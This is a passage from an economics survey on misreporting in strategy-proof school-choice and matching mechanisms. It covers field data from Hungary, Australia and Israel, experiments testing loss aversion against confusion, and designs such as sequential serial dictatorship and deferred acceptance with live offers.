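An applicant can also understand the rules and still leave out a school because she thinks she won't get in. If her chance there is zero, she loses nothing. Otherwise, she has misjudged her chances and given up something of value. Even a 1% chance of a $6,600 waiver is worth $66 on average, which justifies adding one line to a form. With ordinary preferences, adding the school could not hurt her, whatever she believed about her chances.

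A policy change in Hungary shows how strongly such beliefs affect lists. In 2012, the government cut the number of funded places in business and economics from 4,900 to 250, and made smaller cuts in law and the social sciences. Shorrer and Sóvágó found that, among final-year high-school students, the share of applications to these fields that contained the mistake rose from 5.5% before the cuts to 24.7% in 2013. The share in other fields stayed about the same.

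The reform also required students who accepted funding to work in Hungary after graduating or pay the money back. This might have made waivers less attractive, but it applied to every field, so it can't easily explain a jump in only some. The published version, *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2024), concludes that applicants make more of these choices when waivers are harder to get. Richer applicants were also more likely to make the mistake, as we would expect if people take less care when they have less to lose.

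The Australian applicants also took more care when the choice mattered. They could revise their lists over several months, and as time passed, more of them left out the cheap version of a course, but fewer were worse off for doing so. Applicants whose entrance scores were higher than a separate measure of their academic ability had predicted also made fewer mistakes that left them worse off. Artemov and colleagues found no evidence that applicants were trying to game the system by leaving courses out.

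Such mistakes may do little damage to the assignment. In a model of a large market where colleges admit applicants by score, Artemov and colleagues assume only that each applicant comes close to her best possible result. Almost everyone may then submit an untruthful list, but the assignment is still close to the one that truthful lists would produce. Applicants leave out colleges that would have rejected them anyway, or that they like less than another college that would admit them.

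This reassurance depends on applicants knowing their chances fairly well. Some clearly do not, since omitting the cheap version of a course changed the result for 14 to 201 of the Australians, and the costly mistakes in Hungary cost applicants $6,600 on average. Mistakes also change who gets a place. In Hungary, waivers that richer students failed to claim tended to go to poorer ones, some of whom would not otherwise have gone to college.

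It also means that an organiser can't treat old lists as a record of what people want. If a reform made good colleges accessible to disadvantaged applicants, they might start listing colleges they had left out before. In simulations of such a reform, Artemov and colleagues found that predictions that held the old lists fixed were wrong for 40% of applicants. The share fell to 4.5% when they estimated preferences by assuming only that each applicant had got her favourite among the colleges within reach.

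### When the best choice is obvious

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people miss a dominant strategy. To see that truthful reporting is best, a participant has to compare her options while holding the others' actions fixed, then repeat the comparison for everything else they might do. Someone who can't reason case by case may notice only that truthful reporting can turn out badly and lying can turn out well.

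A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at every point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result she could get by staying truthful is at least as good as the best result she could get by departing.

Suppose four people compete for prizes of $1.25, $0.75, $0.50 and nothing. In a *static* serial dictatorship, the version described earlier, they all submit ranked lists at the start. Ranking the prizes truthfully is still a dominant strategy, but it fails Shengwu Li's test because a participant who does so may come last and get nothing, whereas she may get $0.75 if she ranks that prize first.

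In a *sequential* serial dictatorship, each person chooses when her turn comes. If the $1.25 prize is gone, she can take the $0.75 prize, and any other choice gets her $0.50 at most. She doesn't have to think about what anyone else might do, because those ahead of her have already chosen and those behind her can't affect what she gets.

The same test separates two auctions that are equivalent for ordinary bidders. Suppose a bidder values a painting at 60. In a second-price auction, a bid of 60 may gain her nothing, while a bid of 70 may win the painting for 10, so the truthful bid is not obviously best. In an ascending auction, she only has to decide whether to stay in at the current price. If the price is 40, leaving gains her nothing, and staying in until 60 also gains her nothing at worst.

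Shengwu Li tested both versions of serial dictatorship in an experiment at Ohio State University. In the static version, 18 groups of four people played ten rounds each. In each round, the computer drew four different prizes worth between $0 and $1.25 and showed everyone their values. It also gave each participant a private priority score from 1 to 10. The participants then ranked the prizes, and those with the highest scores chose first. Nobody told them that truthful ranking was a dominant strategy.

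Participants only had to list four sums of money from largest to smallest, but 29.0% of the lists were in some other order. In 36.1% of rounds, the prizes did not go to the people who would have received them if everyone had been truthful. An untruthful list cost the participant who submitted it $0.21 on average, about a third of what participants earned in a typical round.

Most of these mistakes disappeared in the sequential version. This strongly supports the idea that people fail to recognise a dominant strategy, since the prizes and the best choices were the same in both versions. But the sequential version also removes most of the uncertainty that could lead to disappointment, and Meisner and von Wangenheim point out that the most common untruthful lists in the static version fit their theory.

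A mechanism can't always make the best choice obvious. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can reproduce the results of deferred acceptance in general. A sequential procedure doesn't always remove the problem either. In a school-choice experiment described in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, students submitted their rankings one after another and could see how many seats remained at each school, but some still ended up with justified envy.

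### Explaining the rules as a menu

An organiser who has to keep deferred acceptance can still change how she explains it. The usual explanation follows an applicant's proposals from school to school, which may give the impression that proposing to a popular school uses up a chance. Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2024) suggested telling applicants instead that the mechanism first works out an applicant's menu without using her own list, then assigns her the school on that menu that she ranked highest.

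For deferred acceptance, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas proposed finding an applicant's menu by leaving her out and letting the schools make offers to the other applicants. Her menu is then every school that has a spare seat or has admitted someone with lower priority than she has.

We can check this with Ann, who got no place in the earlier example. Without her, West offers its seat to Cal and East offers its seat to Ben, and both accept their only offer. Cal has priority over Ann at West, and Ben has priority over her at East, so her menu is empty. This is correct, because no list could have got her a place.

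If the other applicants made the proposals instead, the method would give the wrong answer. Ben would get West, where Ann has priority over him, so West would appear on her menu. But if she took the seat, Ben would displace Cal from East, and Cal would then displace Ann from West.

A clearer explanation can help only those who read and believe it. In Israel, applicants who had not read the system's FAQ were more likely to rank an unfunded place above the funded one. They may also have been less careful in general, so this is weak evidence that reading the FAQ would have changed their lists.

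### Able applicants who expect strong competition

In *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?*, Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues reviewed evidence from several countries and found that untruthful lists tend to be more common among people with lower cognitive ability, as we would expect if people are confused. They also tend to be more common among people who expect strong competition, and economists who favour a preference-based explanation rely on this finding.

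Meisner and von Wangenheim argue that if people didn't understand the rules, their chances of admission shouldn't affect how often they misreport. But in experiments, the same person may report truthfully when she has a high priority score and untruthfully when she has a low one. In the static version of Shengwu Li's experiment, the estimates by Hassidim and colleagues imply that about 45% of participants with the lowest score misreported, compared with about 11% of those with the highest.

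Ability can't fully explain the pattern outside the laboratory either. All the Israeli applicants had studied psychology at university and had weeks to prepare their lists and plenty of advice. Those whom no programme was willing to admit were still more than twice as likely as the others to make the mistake. In Australia, applicants with lower entrance scores were more likely to leave out the cheap version of a course than equally able applicants with higher scores. In Hungary, the effect of the funding cuts was smaller among students with better grades but did not disappear.

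Loss aversion can explain why an applicant would give up a chance at a scholarship. Among the Israeli applicants whose lists did not contain the mistake, about 11% received funding. By the formula for adding a small chance of a gain to something certain, an applicant with that chance who is sure of an unfunded place would rather have no chance at the scholarship if her Λ is above about 1.12. She can remove that chance by leaving the funded version off her list or by ranking it below the unfunded one.

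Hassidim and colleagues found this explanation implausible, partly because the applicants they surveyed didn't mention disappointment. This counts against it, but not decisively. An applicant might say "My chances were slim" if she thought it was pointless to ask for a scholarship, but also if she didn't want to get her hopes up.

The effect of competition is inconclusive because it rules out only confusion that produces random errors. An applicant who expects many rivals also gives up on popular schools if she thinks she is in a Boston mechanism, or if she leaves out schools she thinks she can't get into. All three explanations predict the result of the experiment in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, where lower-ranked students who learned that they had been overconfident often became less truthful.

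Good advice should have different effects under the different explanations. An applicant who has misread the rules should change her list once she understands them, but one who fears disappointment has no reason to. Meisner and von Wangenheim observe that training makes some people truthful, while others keep misreporting after many rounds of practice. They conclude that mistakes and loss aversion both contribute to misreporting.

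## Experiments that test disappointment against error

Most laboratory experiments on misreporting attach a sum of money to each school, so a list is untruthful if it ranks a smaller sum above a larger one. It is harder to tell why participants misreport. People who fear disappointment give up on a popular school when they expect to be rejected, and so do people who think they are in a Boston mechanism. An experiment can therefore show that lists depend on beliefs without showing that loss aversion is the reason.

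### Which untruthful lists people submit

In the static version of Shengwu Li's experiment, 72 people submitted ten lists each. Meisner and von Wangenheim found that 71% of these 720 lists were truthful and 87.5% were top-rank monotone, the property their theory requires. But the second figure includes all the truthful lists, which fit ordinary preferences just as well. Of the 209 untruthful lists, 119 (57%) were top-rank monotone. Random misreporting would have produced about 30%, because only 7 of the 23 possible untruthful rankings of four prizes have this property.

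Showing that misreports aren't random is weak evidence for disappointment over error, because people who mistake the mechanism for a Boston mechanism don't misreport at random either. The most common untruthful list, with 38 cases, swapped the best two prizes. Someone trying to secure the second prize in a Boston mechanism would do the same.

The next most common list, with 35 cases, ranked the prizes from worst to best. This is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules, because nobody needs to compete for the worst prize. Even in a Boston mechanism, a participant who ranked it last would still get it if all the others were gone. But someone who expects to get the worst prize might rank it first to avoid false hope, or because she likes getting her first choice. Sixteen of these lists came from participants with the lowest priority score and none from those with the highest. Each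 person submitted ten lists, so a few people may have produced many of the reversed ones, but anyone who had simply misread the instructions should have reversed her list at high scores too.

The theory also allows the list 3-2-1-4 but not 3-1-2-4. The first appeared 23 times and the second 14 times, which only weakly supports the theory.

The counts for different priority scores show where the theory does well and where it does badly.

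| Priority score | Lists | Untruthful | Untruthful but top-rank monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 90 | 35 (39%) | 27 of 35 |
| 2 to 5 | 284 | 115 (40%) | 57 of 115 |
| 6 to 9 | 266 | 52 (20%) | 33 of 52 |
| 10 (highest) | 80 | 7 (9%) | 2 of 7 |

Participants with the highest score were almost sure of the best prize, so they had little reason to fear disappointment. Two of their seven untruthful lists were top-rank monotone, about as many as chance would produce. Across all scores, 90 untruthful lists were not top-rank monotone. If people judge money on a single scale, no degree of loss aversion makes such a list strictly optimal, so at least 43% of the misreporting probably had a cause other than loss aversion.

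Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin analysed the same data with a statistical model. They assumed amounts of loss aversion that would also explain the risk aversion usually seen in other settings, and found that this model fitted the lists better than one without loss aversion. This is also a weak test, because ordinary preferences give participants with low scores no reason to misreport more often, so any theory that predicts this pattern has an advantage. The result does not show whether loss aversion would also fit better than a model of people who misunderstand the rules.

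### Four versions of deferred acceptance

Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues designed a new experiment to test the theory. Their 500 participants were 196 students at Cornell University and 304 people who had taken part in the Israeli psychology match and so had a strong reason to learn how deferred acceptance works. Each participant played ten assignment problems with five schools, and each school was worth a stated sum of money.

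Participants did not have to guess what rivals would do. For each school, the computer drew the participant a score that was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the school would admit her only if that score was above its threshold. She saw the thresholds but not her scores. A threshold of 0.9, for example, gave her a 0.1 chance at that school. The researchers could therefore change her chances directly, without relying on her beliefs about rivals.

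The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the mechanism. In two versions, she submitted a list in advance, which determined either her applications to schools or her responses to their offers. In the other two, she made decisions during the process, either applying to schools one at a time or receiving offers and keeping at most one at a time. Loss aversion should never cause misreporting in the version where she receives offers during the process, because she chooses only among offers she already has.

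The researchers took the distribution of loss aversion from an earlier study, so they could not adjust it to fit their results. The table compares their predictions with the share of untruthful play.

| Chances at the best schools | Predicted, first three versions | Observed, first three versions | Observed, fourth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (3 problems) | 24–31% | 33–48% | 19% |
| Moderate (4 problems) | 12–24% | 30–37% | 16% |
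| Good (3 problems) | 0% | 19–22% | 16% |

These percentages come from the 2022 working paper. Dreyfuss and colleagues report the same patterns in the article that *Management Science* published in 2026. Participants were untruthful less often in the fourth version, and in the other three they were untruthful more often when competition was stronger. They also made the particular deviations that the theory predicts. In some problems, it predicts that loss-averse participants will rank the third-best school first, and this was the most common untruthful choice.

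Lower chances made people less truthful. In the first three versions, the share of untruthful play was 11 to 29 percentage points higher when chances were poor than when they were good. But people still misreported often when the theory predicted they wouldn't. In the fourth version, most untruthful play consisted of turning down offers from low-value schools. Fear of disappointment can't explain this, because someone who turns down a place she already has is taking a risk that such a fear would lead her to avoid. Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues attribute the unexplained 16% to 22% to confusion, careless choices or something another theory might explain.

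They add that they know of no model of misunderstanding that predicts all the patterns they found. But a participant who thinks she is in a Boston mechanism would also play safe when her chances are poor. She would have less reason to do so in the fourth version, where she can see her offers. The thresholds were fixed, so a school could not fill up while she tried another, but she might still have worried about it out of habit. This misunderstanding could produce the first two patterns, though it is less clear that it would produce the same untruthful lists.

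### Changing what people believe about their rank

Meisner, Süer and colleagues, in *Confidence and Information in Strategy-Proof School Choice*, changed people's beliefs without changing their average chances. They placed 384 participants in Berlin in groups of eight and gave each group an easy or a hard set of puzzles. The scores determined the participants' priority order at four schools with two seats each. Each school was worth a different amount of money to each participant, but participants mostly agreed about which schools were good.

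The experiment used the fact that people who do well on an easy test tend to forget that everybody else did well too. The average true rank in a group of eight is 4.5. After the easy test, participants guessed that they ranked 3.5 on average, and 58% overestimated their position. After the hard test, the average guess was 5.1, and 56% underestimated their position.

Each participant then submitted five lists. Meisner and colleagues counted the lists that kept a student out of a better school, which in this setting are exactly the lists that leave her with justified envy. When students did not know their rank, 8.1% of lists did this after the easy test and 15.3% after the hard one, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.048). When students knew their rank, the figures were 15.0% and 16.3%.

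Because students were randomly assigned to the tests, this is better evidence that beliefs affect reports than a correlation between confidence and truthfulness would be. The difficulty of the test should not affect the reports of students who have ordinary preferences and understand the rules. Tiredness or a bad mood after the hard test probably doesn't explain the difference, because it largely disappeared when students learned their rank, which would not have made them less tired. In a later comparison of women and men, the effect was clear only among women.

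The next table separates the two students with the highest priority from those ranked third to seventh. It leaves out the student ranked last, since she has nobody below her to envy.

| What students knew | Top two, easy test | Top two, hard test | Third to seventh, easy test | Third to seventh, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rank nor open seats | 18.75% | 26.25% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Their rank | 16.25% | 8.75% | 17.5% | 22.5% |
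| Their rank and the open seats | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

Among the top two students who had taken the hard test, learning their rank cut costly misreports from 26.25% to 8.75%, though the evidence for this drop is weak because there were so few students (p = 0.09). Among lower-ranked students who had taken the easy test, learning their rank raised costly misreports from 5.5% to 17.5%. Telling applicants their rank may therefore help the strongest and harm those in the middle.

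Meisner and colleagues show that pessimistic students may misreport if they fear disappointment, if they like getting a school they ranked high, or if they think they are in a Boston mechanism. The results do not separate these explanations, and the researchers say that doing so was not their aim.

Some of the misreporting fits none of the three explanations and looks like plain mistakes. In the last condition, students took turns submitting their lists, in order of priority, and could see which schools had seats left, so each could in effect choose an open school with certainty. Even so, 9.5% to 15% of the lists from students ranked third to seventh made them miss a better school that was still open. Top students who knew their rank were also certain to get whichever school they listed first, yet some gave up a better one.

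Lower-ranked students also misreported more after learning their rank even when the hard test had already made them pessimistic, although this increase was not statistically significant. Meisner and colleagues suspect that information gives people a basis for strategising. They cite a 2008 experiment by Pais and Pintér where participants who knew less about the others were more truthful, perhaps because they had nothing to base a strategy on.

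### A choice between two jobs

An experiment can test for disappointment separately only if it leaves participants with almost nothing to misunderstand. Economists ran one like this online in February 2021 with 421 people, mostly students at RWTH Aachen University. Each participant only had to decide which of two jobs to rank first, one paying €10 and the other €4. She got the job she ranked first if it was open, and otherwise she got the other one.

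The instructions stated the chances that only the better job was open, only the worse one was, or both were. At least one was always open, so a participant who tried for the €10 job could not get less than €4. Someone who thought she was in a Boston mechanism therefore had no reason to play safe. A short quiz with explained answers made sure participants knew that both jobs could be open and that everyone would get a job.

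Let *a* be the chance that only the better job is open, *b* the chance that only the worse one is, and *c* the chance that both are. The truthful ranking gets the better job with probability *a* + *c*, and the reversed ranking gets it with probability *a*. If *d* is the difference in pay, reversing costs *cd* on average. With two outcomes, the cost of uncertainty is Λ*d* times the product of their probabilities. The advantage of the truthful ranking is therefore

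*cd* − Λ*d*[(*a* + *c*)*b* − *a*(*b* + *c*)] = *cd*[1 − Λ(*b* − *a*)].

A loss-averse person should reverse the ranking if Λ(*b* − *a*) is greater than 1. This condition does not depend on the pay difference or on the chance that both jobs are open, as long as that chance is not zero. The economists gave half the participants similar values of *a* and *b*, and the other half very different ones.

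| | Similar chances | Unequal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Only the €10 job is open | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Only the €4 job is open | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Both are open | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Λ needed to reverse the ranking | 10 | 1.25 |
| Participants who reversed it | 8 of 209 (3.8%) | 16 of 212 (7.5%) |

Hardly anyone has a Λ above 10, so the reversals in the first group are probably errors. If errors are equally common in both groups, the difference of 3.7 percentage points is the share of people who reversed the ranking to avoid disappointment. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 8.1 points, so the true share could be zero but is unlikely to be much above 8%. If a fifth of participants had a Λ above 1.25 and acted on it, the difference would have been about 20 points.

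In earlier experiments with strategy-proof assignment mechanisms, misreporting rates typically ranged from 14% to 75%. The rate was far lower here, although participants had the same reason to care about money. This suggests that much of the usual misreporting comes from the task's complexity. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since two jobs can be misranked in only one way and four prizes in 23.

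### Does the small effect set an upper bound?

The economists argue that disappointment can explain at most roughly 3.7 points in any matching mechanism. In the theory, disappointment leads nobody with a Λ of 1 or less to misreport. The version with unequal chances should lead everyone with a Λ above 1.25 to misreport, so it misses only people with a Λ between 1 and 1.25. A more complicated mechanism can't add anyone else, because only the probabilities, the values of the outcomes and Λ affect the choice in the theory.

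The gap between 1 and 1.25 may matter because typical estimates of Λ are close to 1. However, people with Λ in this range should misreport only if their chance at their favourite is at most 0.2. They might account for some misreporting among applicants with very low priority, but not for much of it among people with moderate chances.

A more serious objection is that the argument assumes a single scale for all outcomes. This is reasonable for €10 and €4, but not necessarily for a music school and a science school. If participants felt gains and losses separately for each job, the uncertainty would depend on the sum of the two values, €14, instead of their difference, €6. In the version with unequal chances, the threshold would then be 6/(14 · 0.8), or about 0.54. Many more people probably have a Λ above 0.54 than above 1.25. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many families would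 misreport when schools differ in kind.

The short wait between choice and result may also explain the small effect. Participants took 6.3 minutes on average to complete the whole experiment, and they learned their result after a few questions about their reasoning and background. Unlike a family that waits weeks for a school place, they may have had too little time to grow attached to a new expectation. If that explains the small effect here, it also gives reason to doubt that disappointment caused the misreporting in other short laboratory experiments.

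The stakes were small too. For someone with a Λ of 1.5, the reversed ranking was better by the equivalent of €0.12. She might have missed the difference and put the larger sum first. At a Λ of 2, the advantage rises to €0.36, which is still small.

These objections all suggest that disappointment could have a larger effect elsewhere, but the 3.7 points may also overstate its effect here. Reversing the ranking raised the chance of getting the first-ranked job from 0.15 to 0.95 in the version with unequal chances, and only from 0.5 to 0.6 in the other. A participant who enjoyed getting her first choice would therefore reverse the ranking if that pleasure was worth more than €0.75 to her in the first version, or more than €6 in the second. The experiment can't distinguish this motive from loss aversion, but it suggests that few people have either motive strongly when the prizes are money.

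### Goods that people can take home

Money may be the wrong prize for studying the pleasure of getting a first choice, because someone who receives €4 will value it at €4 no matter where she ranked it. Kloosterman and Troyan therefore used real goods to measure whether a good became more valuable to a person who had ranked it higher.

Participants first stated how much money they would accept in place of each of 20 objects. They then ranked five of these: a backpack, a water bottle, a notebook, a mug and a set of pens. The backpack cost about $67 and the pens about $7. Each member of a group of five received one object through either a random serial dictatorship or the Boston mechanism, and then valued it again. If people care only about the object itself, the second value should on average equal the first.

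In the serial dictatorship, people who got their first choice raised their valuation by $2.87 on average, while those who got their fifth choice lowered it by $0.69. Under the Boston mechanism, the average increase for a first choice was only about $0.60, and the average change did not clearly decline with rank. In a regression, however, rank predicted the change in value under both mechanisms.

These changes could also arise even if participants took no pleasure in getting their first choice. Suppose a participant first values the water bottle at $15, then reconsiders and decides it is worth $20. She will rank it higher and give it a higher value at the end. Objects near the top of people's lists will therefore tend to have gained value, and those near the bottom to have lost it. This would also help explain why the pattern is weaker in the Boston mechanism, where people have strategic reasons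 to rank an object high even if they have not come to like it more.

Kloosterman and Troyan compared each participant's list with the values they had stated earlier, and found that only about 40% of lists in the serial dictatorship were truthful. In a survey of deferred-acceptance experiments, most of which used sums of money as prizes, the share was usually between 55% and 85%. The low figure fits their theory, but it would also be lower if some participants had changed their minds after stating their values.

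Participants also took a separate test of loss aversion, in which they chose between a gamble with a possible bonus and a gamble with a possible loss. The results did not help predict anything in the regressions. This is only modest evidence against disappointment as the cause, because the test measured how people feel about losing part of a stated sum, not about missing something they had hoped for.

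### How many people have a Λ above 1?

With outcomes on a single scale, disappointment can explain widespread misreporting only if many people have a Λ above 1. In the meta-analysis cited earlier, 38% of the estimates of λ were above 2, which seems to suggest that many people do. But an estimate often describes the average participant in a study, so the share of people with a λ above 2 may differ. The estimates also may not apply to disappointment, since someone may weigh a fall in her wealth twice as heavily as an equal gain and still feel much less strongly about missing a prize she had only expected.

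The auction experiments described earlier measured loss aversion relative to expectations, and their estimates of Λ were all at or below 1. People with Λ in this range would always rank schools truthfully if they judged the schools on one scale. Many theoretical papers assume that Λ is at most 1, but Meisner and von Wangenheim point out that these papers do so mainly because it makes their models easier to work with.

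The evidence that expectations serve as reference points is mixed. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite supporting field studies by Crawford and Meng on New York taxi drivers and by Pope and Schweitzer on professional golfers. The golf study is a less direct test, because par is a fixed target that may differ from the score a player expects.

Laboratory results conflict. Ericson and Fuster found in 2011 that people's expectations of keeping an object affected how much they valued it and whether they would exchange it, but Heffetz and List obtained conflicting results in 2014. In 2021, Heffetz added a treatment that made the expectations "sink in" and found the predicted effect. Experiments in which people work for uncertain pay also conflict. Abeler and co-authors found support for the theory in 2011, while Gneezy and co-authors found results in 2017 that were hard to reconcile with it.

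Heffetz's result fits the view that expectations need time to become a reference point. If so, school applicants are more likely to act on a fear of disappointment than people in a laboratory. This is hard to test, because experimenters can't easily make participants wait for weeks, and it is even harder to know which schools real families prefer.

### Beliefs matter, but loss aversion is a doubtful reason

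People's reports to strategy-proof mechanisms do depend on their beliefs. The most direct evidence comes from Berlin, where changing only students' confidence changed how often they lost a better school. The experiment with four versions of deferred acceptance also supports this conclusion and found a larger effect, but it changed people's real chances as well as their beliefs about them.

The evidence that loss aversion is the reason is much weaker. Using a distribution of loss aversion from earlier work, Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues predicted that 24% to 31% of play would be untruthful when chances were poor. The experiment with two jobs gave people with a Λ above 1.25 a clear reason to misreport, but only about 4% seem to have acted on it. The designs differ in several ways, including the number of schools and the possibility of ending up with nothing. But if fear of disappointment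 had been strong enough to produce most of the misreporting in the first experiment, it should have produced more than this in the second. Mistakes that become more common when people expect to fail are a more likely explanation for most misreporting when the prizes are money. Loss aversion remains a plausible explanation for a minority, and perhaps for more people when schools differ in kind and families have weeks to get their hopes up.

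## Mechanisms that stay truthful for loss-averse participants

If fear of disappointment makes applicants' lists depend on their beliefs about others, redesigning the application form will not be enough to make those beliefs irrelevant again. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that if deferred acceptance is not truthful for loss-averse students, no other one-shot mechanism can always produce the same assignment in equilibrium. In a one-shot mechanism, every student sends a single message, of any kind, before learning anything about the others.

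### Why a better form does not help

Kim from the earlier example competes with Jon and Lea for one elite seat worth 100, and has a guaranteed local place worth 30. Suppose her score is 0.4 and her Λ is 1.5. Her chance of outscoring both rivals is 0.16. Under deferred acceptance, she needs a chance of at least 1/3 to rank the elite school first, so she ranks the local school first.

Suppose the organiser replaces the lists with another format, such as asking students to spread 100 points across the schools, and hopes that the elite seat will always go to the highest scorer who wants it. If this worked, Kim would get the seat with probability 0.16 by answering as students with her tastes are meant to, and the local school for certain by answering like a student who prefers it. Deferred acceptance gave her the same two options, so she would again choose the local school, and the new format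 would fail too.

The general proof uses the revelation principle, under which the organiser could fill in the new form for students without changing the lotteries they face. The best stable assignment depends only on students' rankings and the schools' priorities, so the resulting mechanism would be deferred acceptance.

This argument assumes that the organiser doesn't know what students want. If she knew that everyone preferred the elite school, she could give the seat to the highest scorer without asking anyone, and Kim would have no way to lower her hopes.

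### Letting students choose in turn

With ordinary preferences, the revelation principle also covers sequential mechanisms. The organiser could collect everyone's types at the start and make all the later decisions for them without changing the final lotteries. But a loss-averse student would then have to commit before getting the information that a sequential mechanism would have given her along the way. Meisner and von Wangenheim point out that this information changes what she expects, and so which options she prefers. A sequential mechanism can therefore achieve things that no one-shot mechanism can.

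Suppose the organiser starts with the highest scorer and lets each student in turn take any place that is still open. Kim scores 0.65, Jon 0.50 and Lea 0.40. Kim goes first and chooses between a guaranteed 100 and a guaranteed 30, so she takes the elite seat. When all three submitted lists and Kim had a Λ of 2, she avoided the elite school and ended up envying Jon. When she chooses in turn, neither her Λ nor her beliefs about Jon and Lea affect her choice. Her earlier hopes don't affect it either. They are fixed by the time she chooses, and a fixed reference point never makes the worse of two places more attractive if she judges both on one scale.

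Shengwu Li tested this mechanism, called sequential serial dictatorship, and only 7% of rounds ended with a wrong assignment. If all schools rank students in the same order, it produces a stable assignment and works the same way as deferred acceptance in which schools make offers and students respond live. Every school first makes an offer to the top-ranked student, who keeps one, and the schools she turns down move on to the next student.

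### Live offers when schools have different priorities

Dreyfuss and colleagues prove that in a large market, deferred acceptance with live offers from schools is truthful for any degree of loss aversion and any beliefs, even if schools' priorities differ. They use the news-utility model described earlier.

The proof works backwards from the last decision. Suppose an applicant holds an offer from a safe school worth 30, receives one from an elite school worth 100, and knows that no more will come. If she had planned to refuse the elite school, refusing gives her 30, while accepting gives her 100 plus a felt gain of 70. If she had planned to accept, accepting gives her 100, while refusing gives her 30 minus a felt loss of 70λ. She accepts in both cases, so she can't hold herself to a plan to refuse.

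At earlier points, more offers may still come, and she knows she will take the best of them. Keeping the better offer now never leaves her with a worse school at the end, and it spares her some disappointment on the way. If her expectations rise from 30 to 100 and then fall to 60, her feelings of gain and loss add up to 70 − 40λ, which equals 30 − 40Λ. A direct rise from 30 to 60 would have given her 30, so overshooting by 40 lowers her total by 40Λ. Dreyfuss and colleagues show that holding on to the worse offer leads to more of this overshooting. Keeping the better one is therefore best at this point too, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier decision.

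The other three versions fail because they let her rule out the elite school before she knows whether it would take her.

| Version | How she can rule out the elite school | Truthful at any Λ? |
|---|---|---|
| Students apply, using lists | Rank the safe school first | No |
| Schools make offers, students respond through lists | Rank the safe school first, so that her list refuses the elite school for her | No |
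| Students apply live | Apply to the safe school, which accepts her and ends her search | No |
| Schools make offers, students respond live | She can't, because she can refuse only an offer she already has | Yes |

If her chance at the elite school is 0.1, she will use this option in each of the first three versions once her Λ is above the earlier threshold of 2.22. Taking the option away makes her worse off by her own reckoning. At a Λ of 3, ruling out the elite school is worth 60 to her, while a truthful strategy is worth 55.1 if she learns all at once whether the school will admit her. Dreyfuss and colleagues still favour live offers because they suspect choices like hers are mistakes.

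### Small markets and schools that differ in kind

In a large market, one applicant's decisions don't affect which offers she later receives. In a small one they can, so refusing an offer can benefit even a student with ordinary preferences, as it did for Ann when she turned East down. *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2019) includes a market with four students and four single-seat schools, where every student has top priority at the school she likes least. If schools make the offers and everyone is truthful, each student gets her worst school in the first round. But if one student refuses every school except her favourite, she starts a chain of offers and refusals that ends with all four at their favourite schools.

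Live decisions can also weaken the incentive to be truthful when students apply. Klijn and colleagues show that in their markets, applying to schools in one's true order is no longer a dominant strategy, though it is still best if everyone else follows a fixed list. Rivals who decide as they go can react to events in ways that a fixed list doesn't allow, so beliefs about their reactions may matter.

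According to Dreyfuss and colleagues, Meisner and von Wangenheim show that in markets of any size with only one stable assignment, live offers have an equilibrium in which everyone is truthful. This guarantee is weaker, because it assumes that the others are truthful too.

The proof for large markets also assumes that applicants judge all schools on one scale. Suppose a student has settled on a science school worth 80 to her, and then a music school worth 100 makes her an offer. If she feels gains and losses separately for each school, switching gives her 100, plus a felt gain of 100, minus a felt loss of 80λ, while staying gives her 80. She turns down the better school if λ is above 1.5 (equivalently, if Λ is above 0.5). Ascending auctions have a similar weakness when bidders feel losses in goods and in money separately.

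### A mechanism that is obvious but not truthful

Sequential serial dictatorship is both obviously strategy-proof and truthful for loss-averse students, but the two properties are different. Meisner and von Wangenheim show this with an example adapted from Ashlagi and Gonczarowski. Two schools, East and West, have one seat each. Mia has priority at East and Noah at West. The organiser first asks Mia which school she prefers. If she says East, she gets East and Noah gets West. If she says West, Noah chooses a school and Mia gets the other.

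Suppose Mia values West at 100 and East at 30, and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that Noah prefers East. If she tells the truth, the worst she can get is East, which is also the best she can get by lying. Noah always chooses between certain outcomes. The mechanism is therefore obviously strategy-proof, and with ordinary preferences it always produces the stable assignment that is best for the students.

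But telling the truth gives Mia a 0.1 chance of 100 and otherwise 30. At a Λ of 1.5, this lottery is worth only 27.55 to her, so she prefers to say East. She would tell the truth if she thought Noah's chance of preferring East was above 1/3, so her beliefs matter even in a mechanism where the best choice is supposed to be obvious. An experiment with these rules could help distinguish loss aversion from confusion as explanations of misreporting, because participants who misreport in other mechanisms only out of confusion should tell the truth here.

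The reverse case also exists, since loss-averse applicants with good chances are truthful in deferred acceptance, which is not obviously strategy-proof.

### Sending a message before asking for a report

Phade and Anantharam propose a remedy for cases where participants distort probabilities, as in cumulative prospect theory. The organiser communicates with participants first, and they then report in a single round.

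In their earlier example, a participant values each of two risky tickets at 2, more than a sure 1.99. Suppose the organiser wants to give participants like her one of the two tickets at random, and to give other types the sure 1.99. If she can choose, she may as well toss a coin between the tickets, since each is worth 2 to her. But in a direct mechanism, she reports her type before the organiser tosses the coin. She then faces a lottery over the prizes of both tickets, which she values at only 1.985, so she claims to be a type who wants the sure 1.99.

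The organiser can avoid this by tossing the coin first, telling the participant privately which ticket she would get, and then asking for her type. Telling the truth now gets her a ticket worth 2. Phade and Anantharam call this a *mediated mechanism*. In general, the organiser's message contains the random choices that the participant would otherwise have made herself. The message sometimes has to be private. In one of their examples, one participant will be truthful only if she knows the result of the coin toss, and the other only if he doesn't.

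The impossibility result for one-shot school choice holds despite the failure of the revelation principle. The organiser in that setting wants one particular assignment for each set of preferences, so private coin tosses can't help her.

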